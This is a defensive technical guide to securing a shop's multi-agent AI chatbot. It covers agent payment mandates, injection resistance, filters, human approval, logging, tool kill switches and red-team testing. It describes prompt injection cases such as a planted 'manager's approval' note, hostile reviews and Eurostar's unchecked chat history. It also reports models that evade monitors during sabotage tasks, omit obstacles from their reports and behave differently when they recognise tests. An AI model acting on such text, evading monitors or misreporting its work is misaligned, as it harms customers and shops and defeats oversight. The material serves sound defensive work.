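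The camera case matters most for absent customers, who approve limits before they see a cart. Suppose a seller's description claims that delivery may add $300 to the sofa's price. The customer's agent might draft a limit of $1,400 instead of $1,100, and the customer might approve it without noticing the increase. The shop could then charge $1,400, and every signature, hash and limit check would pass.

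Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that searches AP2 systems for known threats. In the testbed with several agents on each side, it found three of the five threats they had planted. It missed the misleading text, so a clean scan wouldn't rule out this kind of attack.

### Rival schemes

AP2 has several competitors, which don't all solve the same problem. OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after Google announced AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2, says this protocol connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and a single payment system, Stripe's. AP2 works with any payment method. The OpenAI and Stripe protocol may suit a shop that already uses Stripe, but it ties agent orders more closely to one payment company.

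Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, may merge with AP2. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, using both as starting points. A shop with few customers who use agents could reasonably wait for those specifications before building anything.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is mainly for agents that pay for data and online services. A server can tie its payment demand to the exact content of a request, so an agent can't pay for one request and send another. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged it the most mature of the agent payment protocols they assessed.

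Mao and colleagues reviewed 142 academic papers, protocol documents and other sources, and described 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent payment system causes harm in another. For example, a compromised tool can change a payment after the agent has made the right decision. None of the protocols they compared protects all five of the areas they considered: the agent's reasoning, its payments, its dealings with other agents, the wider market and legal compliance. This supports keeping the shop's own checks whichever protocol it adopts. The survey is less helpful on card payments because it concentrates on blockchains and online services.

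### Checks the shop must make itself

AP2 requires the merchant to verify the signatures, match the hash to the cart and test every limit it receives. Ordinary code has to do this even if the merchant uses agents. The merchant may hire another company to run the checks, but shouldn't accept the shopping agent's assurance that they passed.

For an absent customer, the furniture shop's code could look like this:

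```
accept_agent_order(open, closed, token):
    require all signatures are valid
    require a trusted party signed open
    require open has an expiry date that has not passed
    in one database transaction:
        cart = lock the latest cart signed for this session
        require closed.checkout_hash == hash(cart.signed_copy)
        for each limit in open:
            require the code recognises the limit
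            require the cart meets it
        require no other order here has used open
        save the order as "unpaid" and mark open as used
    ask the processor to take cart.total using token
```

The expiry check is stricter than AP2, which recommends a short life for open mandates but makes the expiry date optional. If a mandate had no expiry date, an agent could buy the sofa two years after the customer had bought one elsewhere.

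The check for earlier orders fills a larger gap. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to approve several carts with the same open mandate, but it allows payment companies to reject the extra ones without requiring them to. The binding requirement is therefore on the agent, which AP2 itself treats as a potential attacker. The furniture shop can refuse a second sofa, but it can't see the agent's orders from other shops, which only the payment companies can catch. If a payment fails, the shop should release the mandate so that the agent can try again.

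The shop's code has to treat any limit it doesn't recognise in a customer's mandate as a failed check. If it skips a limit on delivery dates, for example, a sofa could arrive while the customer is abroad.

The shop should also ask its processor whether it reads price limits in cents or dollars. AP2's documentation defines them in cents, so $1,100 is 110000, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 110000 as dollars would allow a purchase of up to $110,000.

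A valid mandate doesn't prove that the money has arrived, so the shop's usual payment checks still apply.

### Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

AP2 defines what evidence each side should have, but not who pays when an order is disputed. Its specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and its documentation describes the mandates as evidence that can help payment networks assign liability. For example, a card network could compare the customer's complaint with the cart the customer authorised.

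In some disputes, that evidence would clearly indicate who was at fault. If the customer authorised a grey or green sofa and the shop accepted an order for a red one, the shop failed a check that AP2 requires. If the signed cart says grey and a red sofa arrives, the shop sent the wrong goods.

The evidence helps less when the agent stays within its limits. Suppose the customer asked the agent for a green sofa, but the agent drafted a mandate that allowed green or grey, and the customer approved it without reading closely. The records show a valid order for a grey sofa, but not whether the customer, the agent's provider or the shop should pay to send it back. Mao and colleagues note that an agent's errors may involve the companies behind its model, its software and its tools, which makes responsibility hard to assign and weakens each company's reason to invest in security.

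The shop may be responsible if its own chatbot misled the customer's agent, for instance by giving the wrong width for the sofa. The Air Canada ruling suggests this, but in that case a person, not an agent, relied on the chatbot's answer.

When an outside seller supplies the goods, the mandate may name only the furniture shop. The shop should record which seller supplied the item and its description. Without that record, it may be unable to recover the cost from that seller.

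The shop also needs to keep exact copies of the signed cart, mandates and receipts, because nobody can recalculate the hash from a summary of the order. AP2 sets no retention period. Aviv and colleagues list deletion requirements as a threat because complying with them can destroy evidence, so the shop should decide in advance which records it may lawfully keep until the time for disputes has passed.

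For the grey sofa, a clear returns policy may cost the shop less than a dispute over evidence. The shop can include the policy in the signed cart, so that the customer's agent receives it before ordering and both sides have the same terms afterwards.

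## Adding filters, human approval and monitoring

Server-side checks stop the furniture shop's agents from refunding the wrong order or charging the wrong price, but they don't catch a convincing lie about a broken lamp or a wrong promise in a reply. Developers also sometimes forget to write a check. The shop can catch some of these failures by choosing a model that resists injections, filtering text, having staff approve certain actions and watching for unusual activity. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, so the shop should add them without relaxing any server-side check.

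### How well current models resist injections

AI companies now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models. Several use tests of indirect injection from the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 0.7% |
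| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 0% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*, the GPT figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Gemini figures from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). They can't be used to rank the three companies, because the sets of attacks differed and the Gemini figures are reported without the number of attempts. Google limited Carbon to selected security teams at launch, so most shops couldn't use it.

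The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. Strong attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been higher:

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% after 10 attempts

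1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99% after 100 attempts

The gap suggests that some of the tested situations withstand almost every attack, while others fail quickly. A shop can't tell in advance which kind its chatbot presents.

GPT-6 Astra did better against OpenAI's own automated attacks, resisting 99.79% of indirect injections and 99.99% of users' attempts to override its instructions. But OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker of this kind, so Gray Swan's test is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

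How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. A furniture shop's chatbot doesn't closely resemble either setup, but the result is a good reason not to let its agents click through the shop's admin pages.

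Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the older figures may not apply to them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the new models after finding they had become worse at resisting users who try to coax them into giving forbidden help.

The newer models also seem better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test could behave better in testing than it does with customers.

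### Where a filter can sit

A filter can check text or actions at several points, and each position has a different blind spot.

| Position | What the filter can check | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The wording of a chat or email | Hostile text already in the shop's records |
| Retrieved text, before a model reads it | Reviews, order notes, sellers' descriptions | False statements that look like ordinary data |
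| Messages between agents | What one agent passes to the next | Claims that an agent has already paraphrased |
| Before a tool runs | The proposed action and its values | Whether the facts behind the action are true |
| Reply to the customer | Links, personal details, promises | Actions the agents have already taken |

Many builders start by filtering the customer's message, but Paul and Nandy point out that such a filter never inspects what agents send each other. It would also have passed the sofa customer's question, which was harmless. Rein Security's researchers reported getting past one of these filters through a retailer's search box. A filter on retrieved text is more likely to catch the sofa note, although the bank bunq's filters missed similar text in a payment description.

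The redesigned furniture shop needs fewer filters between agents because its agents exchange forms that ordinary code can check. The shop should filter the free text that remains in customers' messages, the text sent to the quarantined model, and replies.

Google's Gemini assistant combines filters with fixed rules. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages, emails and files before the planner receives them. Because no detector catches every injection, ordinary code also restricts which web addresses the assistant can open or send information to. The furniture shop could use a stricter rule that allows chatbot replies to link only to the shop's own pages.

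### The case for filters, and attackers who adapt

Filters can work even when the model behind them is easy to mislead. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to find injected text, remove it and pass the rest to the agent. Without a defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded 55% of the time, yet the same model detected and removed injections accurately when given carefully written instructions to look for them. Judging whether a passage contains an instruction seems easier than ignoring the instruction while doing something else. The paper also reports that the method withstood attacks designed to get around it.

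Several filters together may work better than one. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) used teams of specialised agents to detect and neutralise attacks. In one arrangement the agents worked in sequence, and in the other a coordinator directed them. The defence cut the success rate of attacks from 30% to zero on ChatGLM and from 20% to zero on Llama 2.

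That result is weaker than it sounds. The test used 55 different attacks to make 400 attempts, and both models are old. Even if all 400 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.75%. At 100 attacks a day, that could mean about five successes a week. The attacks were also fixed in advance, not adaptive.

The Decoder reports that attacks through web pages succeeded 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and that none succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added a filter for incoming text and another for dangerous actions. A test that Anthropic commissioned for its coding tool also found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. However, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports an attack aimed specifically at the protected coding tool that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a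 small sample. That rate doesn't transfer to a shop, because a coding tool can do far more than a payment agent with one narrow refund tool. The gap between the two results is still a good reason to distrust a test that finds no successful attacks when the attacker didn't adapt to the defenses.

Other evidence also suggests that safeguards don't reliably stop attacks. Paul and Nandy cite a 2026 review of 78 studies by Maloyan and Namiot, which found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. On Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate at the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. *PromptArmor* is the main evidence that a defence can work, but the people who built the defence also created the adaptive attacks used to test it.

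Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study that used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. A vendor that advertises thousands of blocked attacks should therefore be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

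The same researchers built a training method that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

Filters can also block legitimate work. In one of the study's tests, a filter called PromptGuard discarded any document it flagged, and the agent it protected finished only 16% of users' tasks while under attack. At the furniture shop, a seller could plant a suspicious sentence in a review of a rival's lamp and make the chatbot unable to discuss the lamp. *PromptArmor* avoids this by removing just the suspicious sentence, if the filter finds the right one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers with its own tests, found no defence that was trustworthy, useful and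 fast at once.

### Eurostar's unprotected chat history

A filter has to check everything the model will read, including earlier messages in the same chat. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found that Eurostar's customer service chatbot didn't do this, one of four flaws described in CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the customer's browser sent the chat history back to the server, which properly checked only the newest message. Someone could therefore alter an earlier message, and the model would read it without the filter having checked the change.

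Eurostar fixed the flaws in its chatbot and said that customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. In an online critique, mldangelo argues that Pen Test Partners showed no access to other customers' data and no unauthorised action. That is a fair objection to calling the flaws severe, but it holds only because this chatbot could do so little. In Akamai's Varda demonstration, a made-up payment result in the conversation was enough to get a free ticket.

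The repair is for the server to keep its own copy of the conversation and accept only the new message from the browser:

```
on_message(conversation_id, text):
    chat = stored conversation(conversation_id)
    require chat.customer == session.customer
    run the filter on text
    add text to chat
    send chat to the intake agent
```

Another of the four flaws was that Eurostar's server didn't properly verify conversation and message numbers. The second line of the function fixes this. Without that line, one customer could continue or read another's chat.

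Eurostar also got into a dispute with the researchers who reported the problem. They were allegedly told that their actions could look like blackmail (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A shop that invites outsiders to report flaws needs someone who reads the reports and knows how to answer them.

### Nine real alarms among 239

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the furniture shop's 10,000 daily chats contain an attack and a filter catches 90% of attacks. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2.3% of honest chats, the false-alarm rate that Paul and Nandy give for the classifier in their tests:

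10 × 0.90 = 9 real alarms

9,990 × 0.023 ≈ 230 false alarms

Only nine of the filter's 239 daily alarms, fewer than 4%, are real attacks, and the filter misses one other attack. If it ends every chat it flags, the shop turns away 230 honest customers a day. Staff who instead spend three minutes checking each alarm would work about 12 hours a day to find the nine attacks.

The calculation assumes one check per chat. If the shop puts the same filter at five points, and the errors at each point are independent, the share of honest chats with at least one false alarm is:

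1 − 0.977^5 ≈ 11%

That is about 1,100 chats a day, so builders who add filters at every position should measure false alarms for the whole chain as well as for each filter.

Reducing false alarms would help the staff more than catching the tenth attack. Lowering the share of honest chats wrongly flagged to 0.1% would remove about 220 false alarms, while catching every attack would add one real alarm. Vendors tend to advertise the share of attacks caught, so a buyer has to ask for the false alarm rate, measured on the shop's own chats.

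The shop can also ignore alarms unless the flagged chat asks for something that could do harm. Suppose 200 of the day's chats ask for a refund, including all ten attacks. Among these, the filter correctly flags nine attacks and wrongly flags about four of the 190 honest requests. Staff review those 13 or so refunds, and everyone else gets an answer as usual. This won't catch an attack that only makes the chatbot say something false.

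### Which actions need a person

A written instruction to ask before acting helps, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. Without a written confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time. With a policy telling it when to ask the user, the rate fell to 4.3%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more, from 38.0% to 7.4%. Because both models still made unauthorised transactions with the policy in place, code in the refund tool, not the payment agent, should decide when a refund goes to staff.

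Who should approve an action depends on who could be harmed by it. Google's assistant prompts its user to confirm high-impact actions, which protects the user from a hostile web page. The furniture shop similarly has customers confirm the total on the payment page. But a dishonest customer would confirm an undeserved refund, so an employee has to approve actions that put the shop's money at risk.

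Human approval makes most sense for actions that are expensive, hard to reverse and fairly rare. At the furniture shop these include refunds above $300, exceptions to the returns policy, replacement payments after a refund fails, and disputed changes to an account. Refunds that exceed the shop's spending caps also go to staff. Order lookups don't need approval, and neither do most refunds for an $89 lamp.

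The main problem with human approval is the number of requests. If an employee spends four minutes on each of 200 refund requests a day, the reviews take more than 13 hours. Reviewing only requests over $300 would take 80 minutes if there were 20 of them. A larger workload also encourages carelessness. In the alarm example, someone who approved all 239 flagged chats without reading them would be right 96% of the time and would rarely be reminded why the reviews matter.

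The shop can limit how many decisions each reviewer makes in a shift and occasionally insert a false claim to test whether reviewers catch it. It should also track how often reviewers reject a case. If they approve everything for a month, either the shop is sending them the wrong cases or they have stopped checking them.

Approvers can be misled, just as models can, so the approval screen should take its facts directly from the shop's records: the item, the price paid, the delivery date, earlier refunds, recent account changes and the policy rule that applies. It can show the customer's message and photo in a separate box labelled as the customer's claim. Any agent's summary should come last.

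The approval must also apply to one exact action. When an employee approves a $1,080 refund for a sofa, the software saves the order, the item and the amount, and the refund tool accepts only those values. If any of them changes, the employee has to approve the refund again. An unused approval should expire after a day, because the customer may have received a replacement in the meantime.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

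When a false refund gets through, investigators have to follow it across four agents. Every chat therefore needs one number that appears in every log entry, whichever agent did the work. The shop should record:

- each form that an agent received or sent, and the model version it used
- each tool call, with its values and the result of every server-side check, including refusals
- each stored field a model read, and who wrote it
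- each filter result and staff decision

Recording who wrote each field would have made the sofa case quick to solve, because the log would have shown that the "manager's approval" came from the customer. The log should not include login codes or card numbers.

Ordinary software should write these entries, and no agent should be able to edit them, because an agent's own account can leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to thezvi. A model's written reasoning is useful to investigators, but it isn't complete evidence. When testers asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade monitors, including those that read its reasoning.

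Paul and Nandy's monitor compares messages between agents with a map of which agents normally contact which others. It looks for unexpected recipients, unusual numbers of messages, odd content and steps in the wrong order. The furniture shop's fixed plans make this easier because they specify which steps belong to each request.

Some events should raise an alarm the first time they happen. An order-status plan should never lead to a refund request, and the data agent should never contact the payment agent directly. The refund tool will reject an order that belongs to another customer, but somebody should still find out why an agent submitted it.

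Other events are suspicious only in large numbers. Suppose the shop normally pays four automatic refunds an hour. If refunds arrived independently and at a steady rate, an alarm set at 11 an hour would go off by chance about once every two weeks. Real refunds cluster in the evenings and after Christmas, so the shop should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. It should also count refunds by product and by reason, since a trick that spreads online may show up as a sudden rise in refunds for broken lamps.

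### Switching off one tool

If refunds rise sharply at midnight, the employee on duty needs to stop them without closing the shop. Each tool should have its own switch, which the code behind the tool checks before doing anything:

```
before any tool runs:
    if the tool's switch is off, or cannot be read:
        save the request for staff
        tell the customer a person will reply
        stop
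```

When an employee turns off the refund switch, customers can still buy a sofa or track an order, but those who ask for a refund join a queue. The agents can't change the switch, and it doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to stop.

The switch also has to stop the background program that resends unanswered refunds. If it blocked only new requests, that program would keep paying false claims. Staff should also ask the processor which pending refunds it has already made. As a backup, the shop can use separate processor credentials for refunds and sales, so that it can cancel the refund credentials without affecting sales.

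Staff also need a way to switch off individual sources of text. If a hostile review is misleading the chatbot, they can stop sending reviews to any model while still showing them on the product page. The chatbot temporarily can't tell customers what other buyers thought, but it can still give prices and sizes.

Any employee on duty should be able to turn a tool off, since a needless shutdown costs far less than a night of false refunds. Turning it back on should require a manager who knows what caused the alarm. If an alarm goes off when nobody is working, the shop can let the software switch off refunds, though an attacker could then trigger the alarm on purpose. Refund requests would go into a queue, so honest customers would wait until morning for their money but wouldn't lose it.

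## Testing the system and deciding whether to launch

The furniture shop now has permissions, server-side checks, filters and a switch for each tool, but nobody has tested how they hold up together under attack. The testers should work on a full copy of the system, with invented customers and the payment processor's test mode, so that a successful attack does no real damage. They should test the ordinary code, which almost always gives the same answer to the same request, before the less predictable models.

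### Calling the tools without a model

A short program can call each tool directly, using the kind of values a misled agent might send. The table gives a sample.

| Tool | Call to try | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Another customer's order number | No rows |
| Checkout | Minus 13 lamps | Refusal |
| Payment notice | A genuine $89 lamp payment attached to a sofa order | The sofa stays unpaid |
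| Discount | One single-use code in two checkouts at the same moment | One discount |
| Refund | A lamp delivered 31 days ago, with no staff approval | Refusal |
| Refund | The same lamp twice, after the processor's first reply gets lost | One refund |
| Password reset | An email address that the caller supplies | Refusal |
| Agent order | One open mandate for two sofas | One order |
| Any tool | A valid call while the tool's switch is off | The request goes to staff |

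Each test call that a tool should refuse needs a matching call that it should accept. For example, the tool must still refund a lamp delivered 30 days ago. Otherwise, a tool that refuses everything would pass. After each call, the testers should check the database and the payment processor's records instead of trusting the tool's reply, because a tool can return an error after the money has left. Calls that arrive at the same moment can produce different results from one run to the next, so the testers should repeat those tests a few hundred times.

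A failure here should stop the launch whichever model the shop uses. If the refund tool refunds another customer's order when a test program sends the request, it will also do so when a misled agent sends it, and a better model only makes that request less frequent.

Code can check only the information it receives. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes this limit in ToolGuard, a system that generates code checks from a company's written policy. Those checks don't receive the conversation, so they can't tell whether an agent followed the required steps in it, such as getting the customer's agreement. The furniture shop avoids this problem by recording the customer's agreement as a click on the payment page, which code can look up. Moving rules into code doesn't have to make a chatbot less useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) did this for simulated airline and retail agents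 and reports that task success held up in conversations where the code had blocked a call.

### Taking over one agent at a time

Next, a tester replaces one agent with a script that can send any form and call any tool that the agent's credentials allow. The test assumes an attack has already taken control of the agent, so the tester doesn't have to write text that would trick it. The tester then records the most serious harm they were able to cause.

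| Agent under the tester's control | Worst result in one chat | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | A false damage claim on any of this customer's recent orders | Ownership, deadline and refund limits |
| Planner | False promises, or a message asking the customer for card details | Fixed wording for prices, deadlines and emails |
| Data agent | A wrong delivery date or order status | The refund tool reads the records itself |
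| Payment agent | Automatic refunds on every eligible item this customer bought | Refund limits and the original card |

If the script gets further than the table allows, the developers have found a missing check. For example, the planner's credentials may also work on the refund tool because someone copied them during development.

If all four agents run on the same model, one trick could work on all of them. The testers should therefore also test with all four agents under their control at once, and add up the damage if this happened in every chat for a day. In that case, the per-customer limits help little, and the shop-wide refund cap is the main protection.

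### Attacking the whole chain

The testers now begin to attack the agents as an outsider would, through all seven entry points in the threat table. Through each one, they try to get an undeserved refund, see another customer's data and change an account. Some attacks take several steps. For example, to repeat the sofa attack, a tester plants the delivery note, moves the test system's clock forward a week and opens a harmless chat. Each agent should run on the model it will use after launch, because OMNI-LEAK's results depended heavily on which role the weaker model had.

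Testers count an attack as successful only if money, data or account state changes. They compare the database, the processor's records and outgoing email before and after each attempt, because a program that only searched replies for the word "refunded" would count "I can't confirm that we refunded you" as a theft. To detect leaks, they fill the test database with invented addresses and search for those addresses in everything the chatbot sends. Testers should count false promises separately, because these can also cost the shop money.

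Testing one entry point may reveal little about another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical hostile text either in a tool's results or in the description the model reads to learn what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through results and 6.8% through descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the more resistant model became the more vulnerable one when the text moved. Most models changed less dramatically, and outsiders can't edit the furniture shop's tool descriptions unless the shop installs somebody else's tools. But a model that ignores hostile instructions in reviews could still follow them in an email.

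The testers also have to revise attacks that fail. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes doing this with the UK's AI Security Institute. The strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, written for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but filters are also more vulnerable to revised attacks. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through after an automated attacker had six rounds to rewrite its text.

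CAISI developed its attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. The furniture shop should likewise keep some attacks from its developers until the final test, or they may fix only the examples they have seen. It should also run the attacks once with the filters off, to learn how many of them the rest of the design can stop.

### Counting the honest customers who still get help

A chatbot that refuses every request would pass all the attack tests, so the testers also need to test the chatbot on a sample of real past requests, with personal details removed, in roughly the proportions the shop receives them. The chatbot handles a request successfully if it changes the right record and nothing else, and its reply contains the facts the customer needs.

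They should run part of the sample again with hostile text present, such as a question about a lamp that has a malicious review. *SecOPD* (2026) explains that AgentDojo reports success on honest tasks with and without an attack, as well as the attacker's success. If they measured only the attacker's success, a filter that blocks the attack by discarding all the lamp's reviews would look perfect.

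Suppose the chatbot completes 380 of 400 honest requests, or 95%. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. At 10,000 chats a day, that range means about 300 to 800 unhappy customers daily.

Running these tests with simulated customers is cheap, but the results can make the chatbot look better than it is. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real people. Employees who haven't worked on the chatbot should also try it, with tasks to complete but no script.

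### What a clean result proves

Suppose that 300 attacks all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test gives reasonable grounds to rule out rates above 1%, but not lower ones. For any large number of attempts *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never would.

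| Success rate to rule out | Attacks that must all fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A rate well below 1% can still be dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 63%

A system with that flaw would also have a 55% chance (0.998^300) of passing the 300-attack test.

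The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but test attacks rarely are. If the 300 attempts are ten wordings tried 30 times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the shop has only ten independent results. The limit is then about 26% instead of 1%. When some attacks succeed, testers can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related attempts, as *PACE* (2026) does. Resampling doesn't help when no attack succeeds, because every resample also contains zero successes. The cautious choice is to count each technique only once.

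Splitting the results by entry point and goal has a similar drawback. With seven entry points and three goals, 300 attacks leave about 14 for each combination, and even if all 14 fail, the true success rate could still be 19%. CAISI nevertheless recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous one. The shop should do so and use most of its attempts on the combinations that could do it the most harm.

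CAISI also found that trying each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so the shop should repeat its most promising attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each test query is to cause a failure, then forecasts failures across up to a thousand times as many queries from the ones most likely to cause them. This could help a shop whose trial covers 500 chats but whose chatbot will handle millions a year, though it can't forecast a technique that nobody has thought of.

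A larger sample doesn't help if the attacks are weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much an attack's failure reveals from how often the attack breaks unsafe systems and how often it breaks safe ones. In one illustration, a single failure of an attack that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones reveals as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm. The furniture shop can check its attacks by running them on its original, unprotected design. If the sofa note fails there too, its failure against the new design isn't evidence that the new design is safe.

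Some attackers will also wait until launch to attack. A compromised courier company, for example, could send honest tracking updates during testing and hostile ones afterwards. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that making pre-launch tests stricter cannot remove this risk if the attacker keeps access and nobody checks the system after launch. In trials on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an attacker who waited caused about two extra security violations in the next four tasks. In another test, continued monitoring that could withdraw the agent's permission cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

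### What public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help the shop choose a model, but none of the main ones resembles its whole system.

AgentDojo comes closest to testing attacks through hidden text. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it plants instructions where an outsider could have written them, such as an email body, and uses code to check whether the harmful action happened. Of its 949 combinations of legitimate task and attack, 560 involve office work and only 144 involve banking, so the overall score mostly reflects office work. Its fixed attacks are also becoming too easy for models to resist. They succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' version never worked on GPT-5.5.

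tau-bench tests customer service. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), and compares the final database with the correct one. Sierra, the company behind it, says that leading models routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks in its older domains at the first try. Its newer banking test, *τ-Knowledge*, makes agents search 698 documents for the rules. GPT-5.5 led the published results with 37.4% at the first try, but it completed only 20.6% reliably over four tries. Newer models may do better, but the drop matters to a shop that has to treat every customer correctly. *J-tau* (2026) warns that tau-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks and that its scoring flatters some models.

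tau-bench has no attackers, so IBM researchers turned 50 of its tasks into attacks by dishonest customers and called the result tau-break. Nakash and colleagues count a success only when the agent carries out the forbidden action, not when it merely makes a mistake. On the airline tasks, an ordinary simulated customer got GPT-4o to break the rules 42.5% of the time. One that had studied the policy succeeded 70% of the time, and at least once in four tries on 85% of the tasks. Those are 2025 models, but Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests suggest that newer ones still have the problem.

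In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present StakeBench, a test of who is harmed when browser agents working for shoppers are attacked. They planted hostile reviews and seller information in a simulated marketplace, and the attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent software and the model. Attacks aimed at the shopper worked about half the time but disrupted the shopper's task in only about 19% of runs, so a shopper might receive the right lamp and never notice that the agent had leaked an address. The furniture shop can likewise record whether each successful attack harms the customer, a seller or the shop itself.

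| Benchmark | Attacker | Missing for the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Someone who plants text the agent retrieves | Dishonest customers, teams of agents, attacks that adapt |
| tau-bench | None | Any attack, teams of agents |
| tau-break | The customer | Hostile text in reviews and orders, teams of agents |
| StakeBench | Mainly reviewers and sellers | The shop's own agents, database and refund checks |

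A good score for one agent may not carry over to a team. In a scenario from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent had to offer a credit after a customer rejected the company's first offer and demanded a refund. A single agent did so in 20 of 30 trials and a team in 14. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it gives the shop no reason to assume its team will match a single agent's score.

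### Deciding action by action

No affordable test can show that attacks never work, so for each action the furniture shop should assume that an attacker fully controls the model, and ask whether it could accept the damage that the other checks would still allow. The table assumes a cap of $4,000 a day on automatic refunds.

| Action | Worst case if the model is fully hijacked | Remaining loss | Decision |
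|---|---|---|---|
| Show order status | Wrong information about the customer's own order | A complaint or a wasted trip | Launch |
| Compare products | Customers buy a poor lamp | About $15 to collect each return | Launch |
| Start a checkout | Wrong goods in the basket | None if the customer reads the payment page | Launch |
| Refund up to $300 | Every false claim that meets the policy gets paid | $4,000 a day | Cap |
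| Apply a discount code | The wrong customers use up a valid code | $5,000 for a $100 code with 50 uses | Cap |
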